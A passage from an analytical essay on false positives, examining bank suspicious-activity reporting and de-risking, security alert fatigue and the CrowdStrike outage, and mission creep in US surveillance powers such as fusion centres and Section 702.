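Law enforcement bases its reply to the banks on the difference between those two sets of figures. A report can be useful without starting an investigation. Suppose police arrest a fraudster whose bank filed a report three years ago that nobody read at the time. They can search the database for the fraudster's name and find account numbers, addresses and business partners that would otherwise take months of subpoenas to collect. US officials searched the database more than 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025.

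The best figures on this come from the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 88.6 percent of the investigations the division opened that year had at least one BSA report about the main subject, but only 11.7 percent began with a report. The division's chief, Guy Ficco, described the data in an IRS announcement (2026) as "often the first signal that something isn't right" and as "puzzle pieces" for building cases. The figures support the "puzzle pieces" description much better than the "first signal" one.

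The 88.6 percent figure may overstate how often reports helped, since a report can exist without having been useful. Two thirds of the investigations had a currency transaction report about the main subject, but banks file those automatically, and anyone who runs a cash business is likely to have some. The IRS also cites a 98 percent conviction rate in cases that had reports, but doesn't give the rate in cases without them.

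People who use the database say it helps. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91 percent found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86 percent had used it to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful, and investigators who find the database worthless may not have replied. GAO, which has less at stake than the banks or FinCEN, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 study and found that most had used the reports in their work. The surveys show that many investigators find the reports useful, but they don't measure how many of the millions filed each year were needed.

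The archive argument is a good answer to Takáts, because his model assumes that the government uses reports to choose whom to investigate. If investigators start with a suspect and search for their name, a million needless reports about other people barely hinder them. Modern software also makes the written descriptions in reports easier to search, so reports are now useful as more than flags.

But if reports are useful mainly as an archive, more of them will nearly always help a little, and there is no obvious reason to wait until a customer looks suspicious. The same argument would justify asking banks for every transaction, and the government would end up watching everyone, as Bostrom's surveillance system would. Using reports as an archive also changes the harm to innocent people. They are unlikely to be investigated, but their names stay in a database that hundreds of agencies can search,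 and they cannot find out or object. Takáts mentions that a bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole for money laundering, which the public heard about because he was famous as a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

### Closing the account

A bank that is worried about a customer can also close the customer's account. De-risking means refusing or closing whole classes of accounts to avoid the cost of monitoring them.

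Suppose a small charity that sends money to Syria earns its bank $500 a year, and checking its transfers properly costs $2,000. The bank loses money on the account even if it is sure that the charity is honest. Now suppose that checking costs nothing, but the bank fears a $50 million fine if the money reaches terrorists. By the threshold formula used earlier for plotters, closing the account is worthwhile if the chance of this is greater than

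$500 / ($500 + $50,000,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000.

The bank uses the same formula but counts only its own losses, not those of the charity or the people it feeds. A private company can therefore set a much lower action threshold than would make sense for society, even if its estimate of the risk is accurate.

Defensive reporting can make account closures more likely. The American Banker opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* describes a suspicious activity report as a formal acknowledgment that a customer presents a higher risk. A bank that files three such reports on the restaurant owner just to be safe has created a record that would look terrible if she turned out to be a criminal. The bank then has a reason to close her account, even though it has learned nothing new about her.

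Remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings home, have been among the businesses hurt most by account closures. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest firm sending money to Somalia, that it would close its account. A London court temporarily blocked the closure, but the two companies later agreed to end their relationship. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of Somali remittance firms after regulators had criticised its controls. Many Somali families depended on this money for food and school fees. When remittance firms lose their bank accounts, some carry cash abroad by plane, which is riskier for them and much harder for the police to trace.

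American charities working abroad complained of slow transfers much more often than of losing an account, according to a survey published in 2017 by the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit groups. A delay can still be serious if the money is for winter fuel or medicine. In 2026, the network produced a report for international evaluators on how US policy since 2016 had affected charities' access to banks, and its representative discussed the report on the podcast AML Conversations.

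Ordinary customers lose accounts as well. In 2023 The New York Times collected many stories of people and small businesses whose banks had suddenly dropped them, leaving some unable to pay rent or staff. These stories do not show how common wrongful closures are, because newspapers hear mostly from people who believe they did nothing wrong, and a few of them may be mistaken or lying. No one has a reliable count of the accounts that banks close because of anti-money-laundering rules. The Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main cause of de-risking, but the cost of following the rules makes accounts less profitable.

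FinCEN accepts that de-risking can defeat the purpose of the system. In a proposed rule discussed below, it warns that customers who lose their accounts may turn to financial services outside the regulated system, where crime is harder to detect. When an innocent remittance firm loses its account and moves to cash, the closure is a false positive, and the authorities also lose information about any guilty customers the firm has.

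### Why the bank won't say

Bank customers have fewer rights than people on the No Fly List, who can now find out that they are on it and sometimes get a summary of the reasons. American law forbids a bank to reveal a suspicious activity report, or any information that would show that one exists, to the person it is about. There are good reasons for this rule, since a launderer who knew about a report could move the money and might threaten the employee who filed it.

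The rule lets banks give customers some explanation, though many have acted as if it forbade any. Under FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, a bank may tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. It may also discuss the dates and amounts of the transactions and ask where the money came from, even if a clever customer could guess from this that a report exists. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026) notes that the regulators seem to have seen the earlier confusion as unnecessary.

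The statement allows banks to explain closures but does not require them to. An employee who says too much may break the law, and the only risk in saying nothing is an angry customer, so many banks will probably keep saying very little. This makes mistakes hard to correct. If the bank had asked the restaurant owner about her three deposits, she could have shown it the till receipts.

US rules from 2026 also bar several regulators from pressing banks to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but unpopular business. These rules do little to protect a charity whose bank closes its account because the account is expensive to monitor.

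### FinCEN's attempt to cut useless reports

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators published answers to four common questions about suspicious activity reports. According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank does not have to file a report just because a transaction is close to $10,000. It needs some reason to suspect a crime, such as a sign that the customer is deliberately keeping transactions below that amount. Banks also do not have to conduct a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. FinCEN (2025) said the answers should let banks concentrate on what is most valuable to law enforcement.

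The most important answer in the new guidance makes it optional for banks to record why they decided not to file a report. FinCEN had encouraged these notes, which added work whenever an analyst cleared an innocent customer, and the Treasury official John Hurley acknowledged complaints that the practice had become "increasingly onerous". In Takáts's terms, the change reduces the work involved in not reporting but leaves the fine for failing to report unchanged. A cautious bank may still keep the notes, since they are its best defence if an examiner later asks why it didn't report someone.

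FinCEN's April proposal (2026) goes further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that examiners took a "zero-tolerance" approach to process and paperwork. The proposed rule would require a bank to establish a programme against money laundering and terrorist financing and carry it out "in all material respects". The programme would need independent testing, staff training, a responsible officer in the United States, and policies based on the bank's own assessment of its risks. Banks would direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to others.

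Once a bank had properly established its programme, only "significant or systemic" failures in running it, not isolated or technical mistakes, would justify a major penalty or supervisory action. Banking regulators using powers delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major supervisory action and consider its views. FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. This matters because a bank that expects punishment for any miss has a strong incentive to report everyone.

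The rule was not yet final in September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) described it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), dated 26 October, lists a matching proposal from the Federal Reserve but no final rule on these programmes. In November, FinCEN also proposed permanently dropping a requirement to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

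The April proposal may not achieve its aim, for several reasons. A bank's programme would count as "effective" if the bank had established and maintained it according to the rules, which tests the programme's design and operation rather than its results. In 2020 FinCEN considered a definition that included giving the authorities highly useful information. That is closer to what most people mean by effective, but it is hard to apply because banks so rarely learn what happened to their reports.

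The proposal might also make de-risking worse. FinCEN expects that if banks can judge customers one by one, they will have less reason to refuse whole categories. But if a bank has to spend more on its higher-risk customers, a charity working in Syria becomes even less profitable, and the bank can still close its account. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether examiners forgive occasional mistakes in practice. Many commenters on an earlier draft, which FinCEN has now withdrawn, feared that examiners would punish banks for moving staff away from low-risk customers.

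Weaker enforcement, however, risks letting careless banks relax. Some banks have barely looked for suspicious transactions, although Takáts treats banks as honest informants. TD Bank, which paid FinCEN a $1.3 billion penalty in October 2024, had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years. In August 2026 UBS Financial Services paid $125 million for wilful violations, its second such penalty. FinCEN says that banks could not get away with programmes that exist only on paper, and failures as large as TD Bank's would surely still count as systemic. Smaller failures are harder to classify, and a bank's lawyers will argue that each one was isolated.

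In December 2026, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, and two other international bodies found that the United States was falling short, which gave some support to critics who want tougher rules. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported the finding. The evaluation (FATF, 2026) describes the country as it was during a visit in March, a month before the proposal, so it assesses the old system, which was already producing 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year.

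## Missed alerts and self-inflicted outages in cyber defence

An organisation that finds a hacker in its network mostly wants to get the hacker out, because there will probably never be a trial, whereas a bank that reports a money launderer is helping the police build a case.

### Why defenders don't wait for the police

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined security records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. In about 19 months, the centre's software blocked attackers at 721,169 internet addresses in 223 countries and regions.

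The network address an attack comes from does not identify the attacker. In November 2021 a hacker took over a server at the American research centre and used it to look for weaknesses in at least 250 computers elsewhere. The attack would have seemed to the people defending those computers to come from the centre.

Investigators who identify a hacker often cannot arrest them. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry, a self-spreading program that had locked files around the world and demanded a ransom, but North Korea was unlikely to hand him over. By Shavell's reasoning, a penalty deters few offenders if they don't expect to face it, so defenders have to rely on prevention.

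### How an attack becomes an alert

Engineers try to remove weaknesses before anyone exploits them, mainly by patching, which means installing corrected versions of faulty software. They never find every weakness, so large organisations also have a security operations centre that looks for attackers who get in. Its tools check logins, files and network traffic against detection rules, such as one that matches when a computer contacts hundreds of others within seconds. Each match produces an alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains that junior analysts sort the alerts and pass serious ones to more experienced colleagues, who investigate.

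A hacker took over an Illinois server after getting in at 3:42 a.m. through a database account that had no password. The break-in set off no alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning other computers, which set off the first one. By 7:11, when an analyst noticed and cut the server off, its activity had set off about 1,100 alerts, while the average machine sets off almost none in that time. Detection limited the damage, but a check for accounts without passwords would have prevented the break-in.

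The same hacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier. Those scans set off five alerts, too few to stand out.

### One real alert in 13,000

Between December 2020 and July 2022, the Illinois centre's network monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alerts, or about 25,000 a day. Yang and colleagues sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
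| Failed attack | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

Researchers call an alert that is correct but harmless a "benign trigger". For example, a rule may correctly report weak encryption on a server that staff have already disconnected and plan to retire. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. More accurate rules would not eliminate these alerts, because the rules already detect the condition correctly and only someone who knows the organisation can tell that it doesn't matter.

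Successful attacks caused 1,114 of the alerts, or about one in 13,000. The noisy break-in of November 2021 seems to account for nearly all of these, and a quieter intruder would have left far fewer signs, so even this rate makes attacks look easier to spot than they are. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 were undetectable from network alerts. The centre therefore missed attacks despite receiving the flood of false alarms that Axelsson's calculation predicts.

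Software dealt with 45 percent of the alerts automatically, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. According to *SherAgent* (2026), an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. Even at 10 minutes each, 13,800 alerts would take about 290 people a full working day. Many alerts need much less time, but nine people cannot look at all of them properly.

The Illinois network is unusually open, because researchers all over the world use it. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000, but it also mentions reports of well over 10,000 and says there is no standard benchmark. In one company's network, a single detection tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week, according to Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

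### Alert fatigue and the Target breach

Alert fatigue is the tendency of analysts overwhelmed by false alerts to miss real attacks. Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts cope by silencing whole categories of alert, skimming for those the software labels severe, and relying too heavily on those labels.

The best-known missed alerts are those at Target, an American retailer. In late 2013 hackers got into its network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, installed malware on its tills and took about 40 million payment card numbers. Target had recently bought detection software from the security company FireEye, and the software raised alerts about the malware before the card numbers left the network. Analysts in Bangalore told the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act. Target learned of the theft almost two weeks later, from the US Department of Justice.

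Yang and colleagues use the case to illustrate how hard it is to find real attacks among noisy alerts. That may be what went wrong, but Target said its staff had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The decision was a mistake, and nobody outside the team can tell how much fatigue contributed to it. As with Rudakubana's referrals to Prevent, the warning reached people who could have acted on it.

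FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had reportedly turned that function off. This was a reasonable precaution, because automatic deletion can disable working computers. In April 2010, McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a vital Windows file as a virus after an update and removed it, causing computers in many organisations to restart repeatedly.

### Making the alarms quieter

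Analysts often fix a detection rule that raises too many false alarms by adding an exception. If an antivirus program keeps triggering a rule meant to catch password theft, they set the rule to ignore that program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87 percent of exceptions were still in force after three years.

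Analysts add exceptions to solve immediate problems, but nobody is responsible for removing them later. Exceptions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only way to detect a particular hacking technique, where a gap matters most. Attackers could also exploit 64 percent of the exceptions based on a file's name or location just by choosing the right filename. An old exception may still be sensible, and organisations can edit their own copies of the rules, so the study cannot establish how many attacks get through. But it does show how a team that adds exceptions to reduce false positives can gradually create misses it never notices.

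Another approach is to keep the alerts and rank them better. Uetz and colleagues gave an alert a higher score if, for instance, its type was rare or several different rules went off on the same computer within a short time. On average, their combined score had a 92 percent chance of ranking a real alert above a false one, compared with 72 percent for the severity labels that many teams rely on and 50 percent for random ranking. Four of the five networks in the study existed only for testing, and researchers staged the attack on the fifth, so alerts from real attacks may be harder to rank.

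AI systems can also investigate alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent missed 14 of 475 real incidents and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless ones. Most cases in that test were real, unlike in an analyst's normal work. If only one alert in 1,000 were real, an agent with the same error rates would pass on about 267 of every 1,000 alerts, nearly all of them harmless. This would still save analysts almost three quarters of the work.

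### EINSTEIN

The US Department of Homeland Security protects the networks of civilian federal agencies with the National Cybersecurity Protection System, better known as EINSTEIN. According to SecurityWeek, the system dates from 2003, had cost more than $1.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2014, and would cost an estimated $5.7 billion by 2018.

GAO's *Information Security* (2016) concluded that EINSTEIN only partly met its objectives. EINSTEIN compared traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, but it could not recognise unusual behaviour, so it could miss new kinds of attack. GAO checked 489 known weaknesses in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and found that EINSTEIN's signatures gave some protection against 29 of them, or about 6 percent. EINSTEIN could block malicious emails but not malicious web pages, and only five of the 23 agencies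 were receiving the blocking service. Agencies and the department sometimes disagreed about whether the department had sent a warning.

Officials replied that EINSTEIN was one of several layers of defence, and that they had aimed it at foreign governments' hackers rather than at every weakness. GAO's findings partly support this, since the signatures gave reasonable coverage of eight of the 12 advanced threats it examined and partial coverage of the other four. But foreign governments have the resources to use flaws that nobody else knows about, and the officials admitted that they could not write signatures for these until someone announced them.

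The Washington Times (2016) reported that Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, defended EINSTEIN because it had already helped the authorities spot attacks. GAO complained that the department had no good way to tell how well the system worked, since none of its performance measures covered accuracy or effectiveness.

GAO now lists all nine of its recommendations as implemented, but two of them required the department only to find out whether broader detection was feasible. One of the new performance measures is how long it takes to collect and connect information about an incident, which is useful but does not show how many attacks the system misses.

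In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malware in an update to network software made by SolarWinds and got into several federal agencies. EINSTEIN, the government's intrusion detection system, did not detect them. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign that December, months after it began, while investigating the hackers' break-in to its own network.

### The CrowdStrike outage

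EINSTEIN watches traffic entering and leaving a network. Falcon, a product of the American security company CrowdStrike, runs on customers' own computers and can stop a malicious program as it starts. Part of it works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that malware cannot load before it. When software in the kernel crashes, the whole computer crashes, whereas a user can reopen an ordinary program after a crash.

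CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon new instructions for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them went wrong:

1. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of instruction with 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values.
2. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first real instructions accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so Falcon never had to read it.
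3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out an instruction that required a particular value in that field. The software that checked instructions before release approved it, because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

The update went to customers all at once. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) called the incident potentially one of the largest IT outages in history.

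*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet services for ransomware attacks when the outage happened. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including systems for fetal monitoring and for viewing scans. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days, partly because staff had to repair each computer by hand. The study could not determine whether any patients were harmed, and some hospitals may have had workarounds.

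The damage came from the access and speed that make Falcon useful, not from a false positive, since Falcon had not mistaken anything for an attack. Government Technology reported that members of Congress questioned whether CrowdStrike should be sending updates so deep into Windows, and that Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, answered that security software needs this access to keep up with hackers. His written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), compared the product to "community immunity", because an attack that CrowdStrike stops at one customer helps it protect all the others; an error can reach all the others in the same way.

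CrowdStrike now releases new instructions to a small group of computers first, and to more only if nothing breaks. Customers can also choose when to receive them. Both changes leave some computers without the newest protection for longer, but the delay seems worthwhile. A few hours' delay matters only if an attacker uses the technique the instructions are meant to detect on those computers in that time, whereas a faulty instruction breaks every computer that receives it.

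Microsoft's laboratory had certified the Falcon program, but the faulty instruction that caused the crash came later. Certifying a product once offers limited assurance if the maker can change the product's behaviour every day.

### Patching in a hurry

Patches can also break systems, and AI has made patching more urgent by finding flaws faster than people did. In October 2026 the authorities called for urgent updates after AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), fixing the flaws caused some limited outages and delays.

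Much larger failures followed in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI was not the cause.

Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that involves the new flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after the PHP patching. The agency said the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. This evidence shows that hurried patching is a real risk, but not that it caused the November failures in general.

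Delaying a patch also has risks. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the attack exploited, but many British hospitals had not installed it. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Attackers can also study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report Google's finding that hackers now use AI for this. Organisations therefore have less time to test patches safely, and the best most can do may be to try each one for a few hours on a small number of machines.

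### Cleaning up other people's computers

Some owners never patch their computers, which hackers can then use to attack others, as happened with the Illinois server. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email, and left behind small programs that let them back in. Many owners removed these, but hundreds of infected computers remained in the United States. In April the FBI got a warrant from a federal court in Texas, used the hackers' programs to connect to the computers, copied the programs as evidence and deleted them. It did not ask the owners first, but tried to notify them afterwards.

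Since 2016 a federal rule has allowed one judge to issue a warrant covering hacked computers in many parts of the country. The FBI has used such warrants several times. In an operation announced in January 2025, it removed Chinese state hackers' malware from about 4,200 American computers.

The case for removing malware without the owner's consent is that the owner may be impossible to reach, the infected computer endangers other people, and hardly anyone would want to keep the malware. The FBI also kept the Exchange operation narrow. It did not repair the underlying flaw or look for other malware, so owners who did nothing themselves were still vulnerable.

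But people are entitled to decide who changes things on their own computers, even when the change is good for them. An owner cannot object in court to a warrant they don't know about, and the judge has to rely on the FBI's assurance that the command is safe. That assurance can be wrong, just as the instruction that crashed CrowdStrike's customers' computers had passed the company's own automated checks. If an FBI command crashed a hospital's email server, the hospital might not know whom to call. Consent matters less when the authorities delete one known file than when they install a patch, which changes how the owner's software works and is much more likely to break something. The Exchange operation was acceptable by this standard because it deleted a known file and did not install a patch, although the FBI could have made it easier to accept by publishing its test results and committing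 to pay for any damage.

### Learning from mistakes

Defenders against hackers find out about many of their mistakes quickly, which gives them an advantage over people who run watchlists or look for money launderers. CrowdStrike wrote a software check for the mismatched fields on the day of the outage and was using it eight days later. The FBI, by contrast, took nine years to discover that an agent had ticked the wrong boxes on Rahinah Ibrahim's form. Staff at the Illinois centre detected 66 percent of successful attacks on the same day, but took 53 days on average to work out exactly what had happened.

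Defenders can also test software by attacking their own network, replaying last month's traffic through a new rule, or crashing a spare computer a thousand times without hurting anyone. Nobody can run comparable tests on teenagers referred to Prevent.

The feedback is best for failures that are obvious and common. A crashed computer is easy to notice, but the SolarWinds campaign showed that a spy quietly copying files is not. Successful attacks can also be too rare to learn much from, even where attempts are constant. The Illinois centre recorded millions of alerts from failed attacks between 2018 and 2022, but only 11 successful attacks.

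It is therefore doubtful that the advantage extends to a catastrophic attack, such as one that shut down a country's power and water for weeks, although some of it probably would. Such an attack might well begin with a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, as thousands of smaller ones do. In that case, better defences against ordinary criminals would help against it too. Stolen passwords were the most common way into the Illinois centre over 20 years, and a hostile government can use them as easily as a thief can.

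Other parts of a catastrophic attack would be new. Criminals who want a ransom need victims who can still pay, so experience with them is a poor guide to attackers who want only to destroy. Engineers cannot switch off a working power grid to see what happens, and a simulation includes only the failures that its designers thought of. An attacker might also wait until they had access to many systems and strike them all at once, in which case defenders would get no clear feedback until the catastrophe.

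The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, the company knew the cause within hours, and the data on the computers was intact. Even so, some hospitals took more than two days to recover. If an attacker had sent out a malicious update in the same way and erased the data, the repair would have taken far longer, and CrowdStrike's engineers might have been locked out of their own systems. Organisations can practise for such an attack by rebuilding their computers from backups and working on paper for a day. This kind of resilience is easier to test than the ability to detect an attack nobody has seen before.

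## Mission creep

Mission creep happens when powers, data or staff justified by one threat come to be used for other purposes without a new justification. Unlike people who defend computers against hackers, who deal with attacks every day, people who guard against a rare catastrophe may go years without seeing one, and they and their tools are often put to other work.

### What counts as creep

Writers on surveillance often use the term "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used it to criticise new technology, but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as a change in the proper work of a data-processing system that transforms the system without people noticing, and is therefore "contestable". The system seems to be doing a bit more of the same until it turns out to be doing something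 different in kind. This definition is fairer than the usual use of the term, because it makes calling a change function creep a demand for a debate, which may conclude that the change was fine.

Mission creep covers powers and staff as well as data. The test is whether anyone openly argued for the new purpose on its own merits, to a body that could say no. That is easier to check than whether a change was perceptible. Suppose a government makes shops keep a register of people who buy chemicals that could go into a bomb:

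- If the police start searching the register for people who make illegal drugs, without asking anyone who could refuse, that is mission creep.
- If Parliament debates whether the police may search it for drug-makers and votes to let them, that is open legislative expansion. It may be a bad law, but voters know who passed it.
- If a police officer looks up what an ex-partner has been buying, that is individual abuse. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA) told Senator Charles Grassley about twelve cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, several of them to spy on lovers.
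- If a manufacturer discovers that a batch is contaminated and shops use the register to warn buyers, that is sensible reuse. The purpose is new, but the justification takes one sentence and hardly any buyer would object.

### Why it happens

A rare threat leaves people and tools idle. Suppose a region expects one serious plot every five years, and 20 investigators need three months to deal with it. They spend 5 percent of their time on real plots. They could spend the rest on weak terrorism leads, but nearly all of those are false because plots are so rare. The rarer the threat, the more tempting it is to have the investigators work on crimes that are certain to be happening, such as drug dealing.

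Data is even easier to divert than staff, because collecting it is expensive but searching it again costs almost nothing. For example, hundreds of agencies can search the suspicious activity reports that banks file. Stateline's *How 9/11 changed the way America surveils its citizens* (2026) describes AI tools that let police officers search several databases at once by typing a question in ordinary language, which makes reuse even easier.

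A power can also expand because the terms that limit it are vague. An official who wants to use it in a new setting can often interpret "terrorism", "national security" or "foreign intelligence" more broadly instead of asking for a new law.

Budgets also encourage mission creep, because an agency can show a committee its arrests but not the attacks that didn't happen. The American airport officers who looked for terrorists among nervous passengers could point only to arrests for other reasons, most often immigration status. Managers can change what an agency does just by rewarding results they can count, even if everyone is honest.

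Finally, people compare each extension with the previous one, not with the original purpose. Ten successive expansions of 20 percent make a programme more than six times as large, without anyone having proposed an increase of that size.

### Secret searches in drug cases

Police who search a house under a warrant normally have to tell the owner. With a delayed-notice warrant, they can search while the owner is out and notify the owner weeks later. The USA Patriot Act, whose full name includes the words "Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism", wrote this power into federal law in 2001.

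Delayed-notice search warrants have mostly been used in drug cases. Federal judges received 16,987 requests for these warrants in the year to September 2023 and refused 73, according to U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Drug offences accounted for 72 percent of the warrants, fraud for 6 percent and weapons for 5 percent. These totals include other kinds of search besides secret entry into a home. Terrorism was already a tiny share in fiscal 2008, when it accounted for only three of 763 requests. When Senator Russ Feingold pointed this out in 2009 to David Kris, a senior Justice Department official, Kris answered that the power was meant for criminal cases, so he was not surprised to see it used against drugs.

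Kris was right about the law. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, covers evidence of any federal crime. Some courts had also approved secret searches before 2001, including in drug cases. The power was this broad when Congress passed it, so delayed-notice warrants don't meet the definition of mission creep, though they are probably its most popular example. The law didn't match the way politicians sold it, which is a serious complaint. Catching that mismatch required reading the bill, because watching for later changes in how the police used the power would not have revealed it.

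### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are offices where federal, state and local agencies share information about threats. State and local governments generally run them with federal support, and every state has at least one. They spread after the September 11 attacks because agencies had held pieces of intelligence about the plot but had not put them together. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told Stateline that the original goal was simply to prevent another terrorist attack.

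In 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a scathing report on fusion centres. Its investigators read 13 months of the intelligence that the centres had sent to the Department of Homeland Security in 2009 and 2010, and found nothing that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department's reviewers had cancelled 188 of 610 draft reports, some because they were useless and others because they might have broken privacy rules. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports that the department published had any connection to terrorism. Many of the others were about arrests for smuggling drugs, cash or migrants. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

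The department called the findings out of date and misleading. Its defenders also argued, reasonably, that the subcommittee's count of formal reports would miss the help a centre gives by passing a tip straight to the FBI.

Fusion centres also had a reason to work on ordinary crime. In 2005 police in Torrance, California, were investigating a string of petrol station robberies when they found that the robbers were raising money to attack military sites and synagogues. Someone looking only for terrorists would have missed them. But the same reasoning would justify investigating any crime, since any crime might be funding an attack, and Congress was funding the centres for counterterrorism. Their work on ordinary crime therefore qualifies as mission creep. The shift has continued, and Kinsey says some centres now support investigations of lower-level crimes.

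### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government promised to target only foreigners. But when an American emails a target, the NSA also collects that email, and the FBI can search its share of the collection for the American's name.

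Until 2024 the FBI could search data collected under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law, for evidence of ordinary crimes as well as for foreign intelligence. Until 2021 its search system also included this data by default, so agents sometimes searched it by accident. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described improper searches for 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence, but only eight of the names had enough of a connection to it to justify a search.

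These searches began as mission creep. Congress accepted warrantless collection because the targets were foreigners outside the country, but the FBI used the results in domestic investigations, where it would normally have needed a warrant to get the same messages. The surveillance court had approved the rules for such searches, but it ruled only on whether they were legal. Congress took up the policy question in January 2018, when the House debated an amendment that would have required a warrant and rejected it by 233 votes to 183. From then on, searches that followed the rules look more like open expansion. The improper searches for protesters and donors still count as mission creep because they broke the rules the court had approved.

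The FBI has since sharply cut its searches for Americans. According to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, they fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In April 2024 Congress banned the FBI from searching solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as threats to life and material that prosecutors must disclose in court. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, attributes much of the low number to new technical controls and more cautious staff.

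The 94 percent fall in the FBI's searches does not mean that the programme as a whole shrank. The FBI holds data on only about 3 percent of the targets, and if an agent searches for 50 names at once and one is American, it counts 50 searches for Americans. Between 2023 and 2025, while the FBI was searching less, the number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 to 349,823, and the number of search terms for Americans at three other agencies, including the NSA and the CIA, roughly doubled to 7,724. More searches are not mission creep, however, if they still serve the original purpose.

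In 2024, Congress also gave Section 702 a new purpose by expanding the definition of foreign intelligence to include international trafficking in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The surveillance court rejected the government's first application in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April, according to ODNI. The change extended a terrorism-era power to the drug war, which is what people complain about with delayed-notice warrants. But this expansion was made openly, with a vote in Congress, court review and a published reason.

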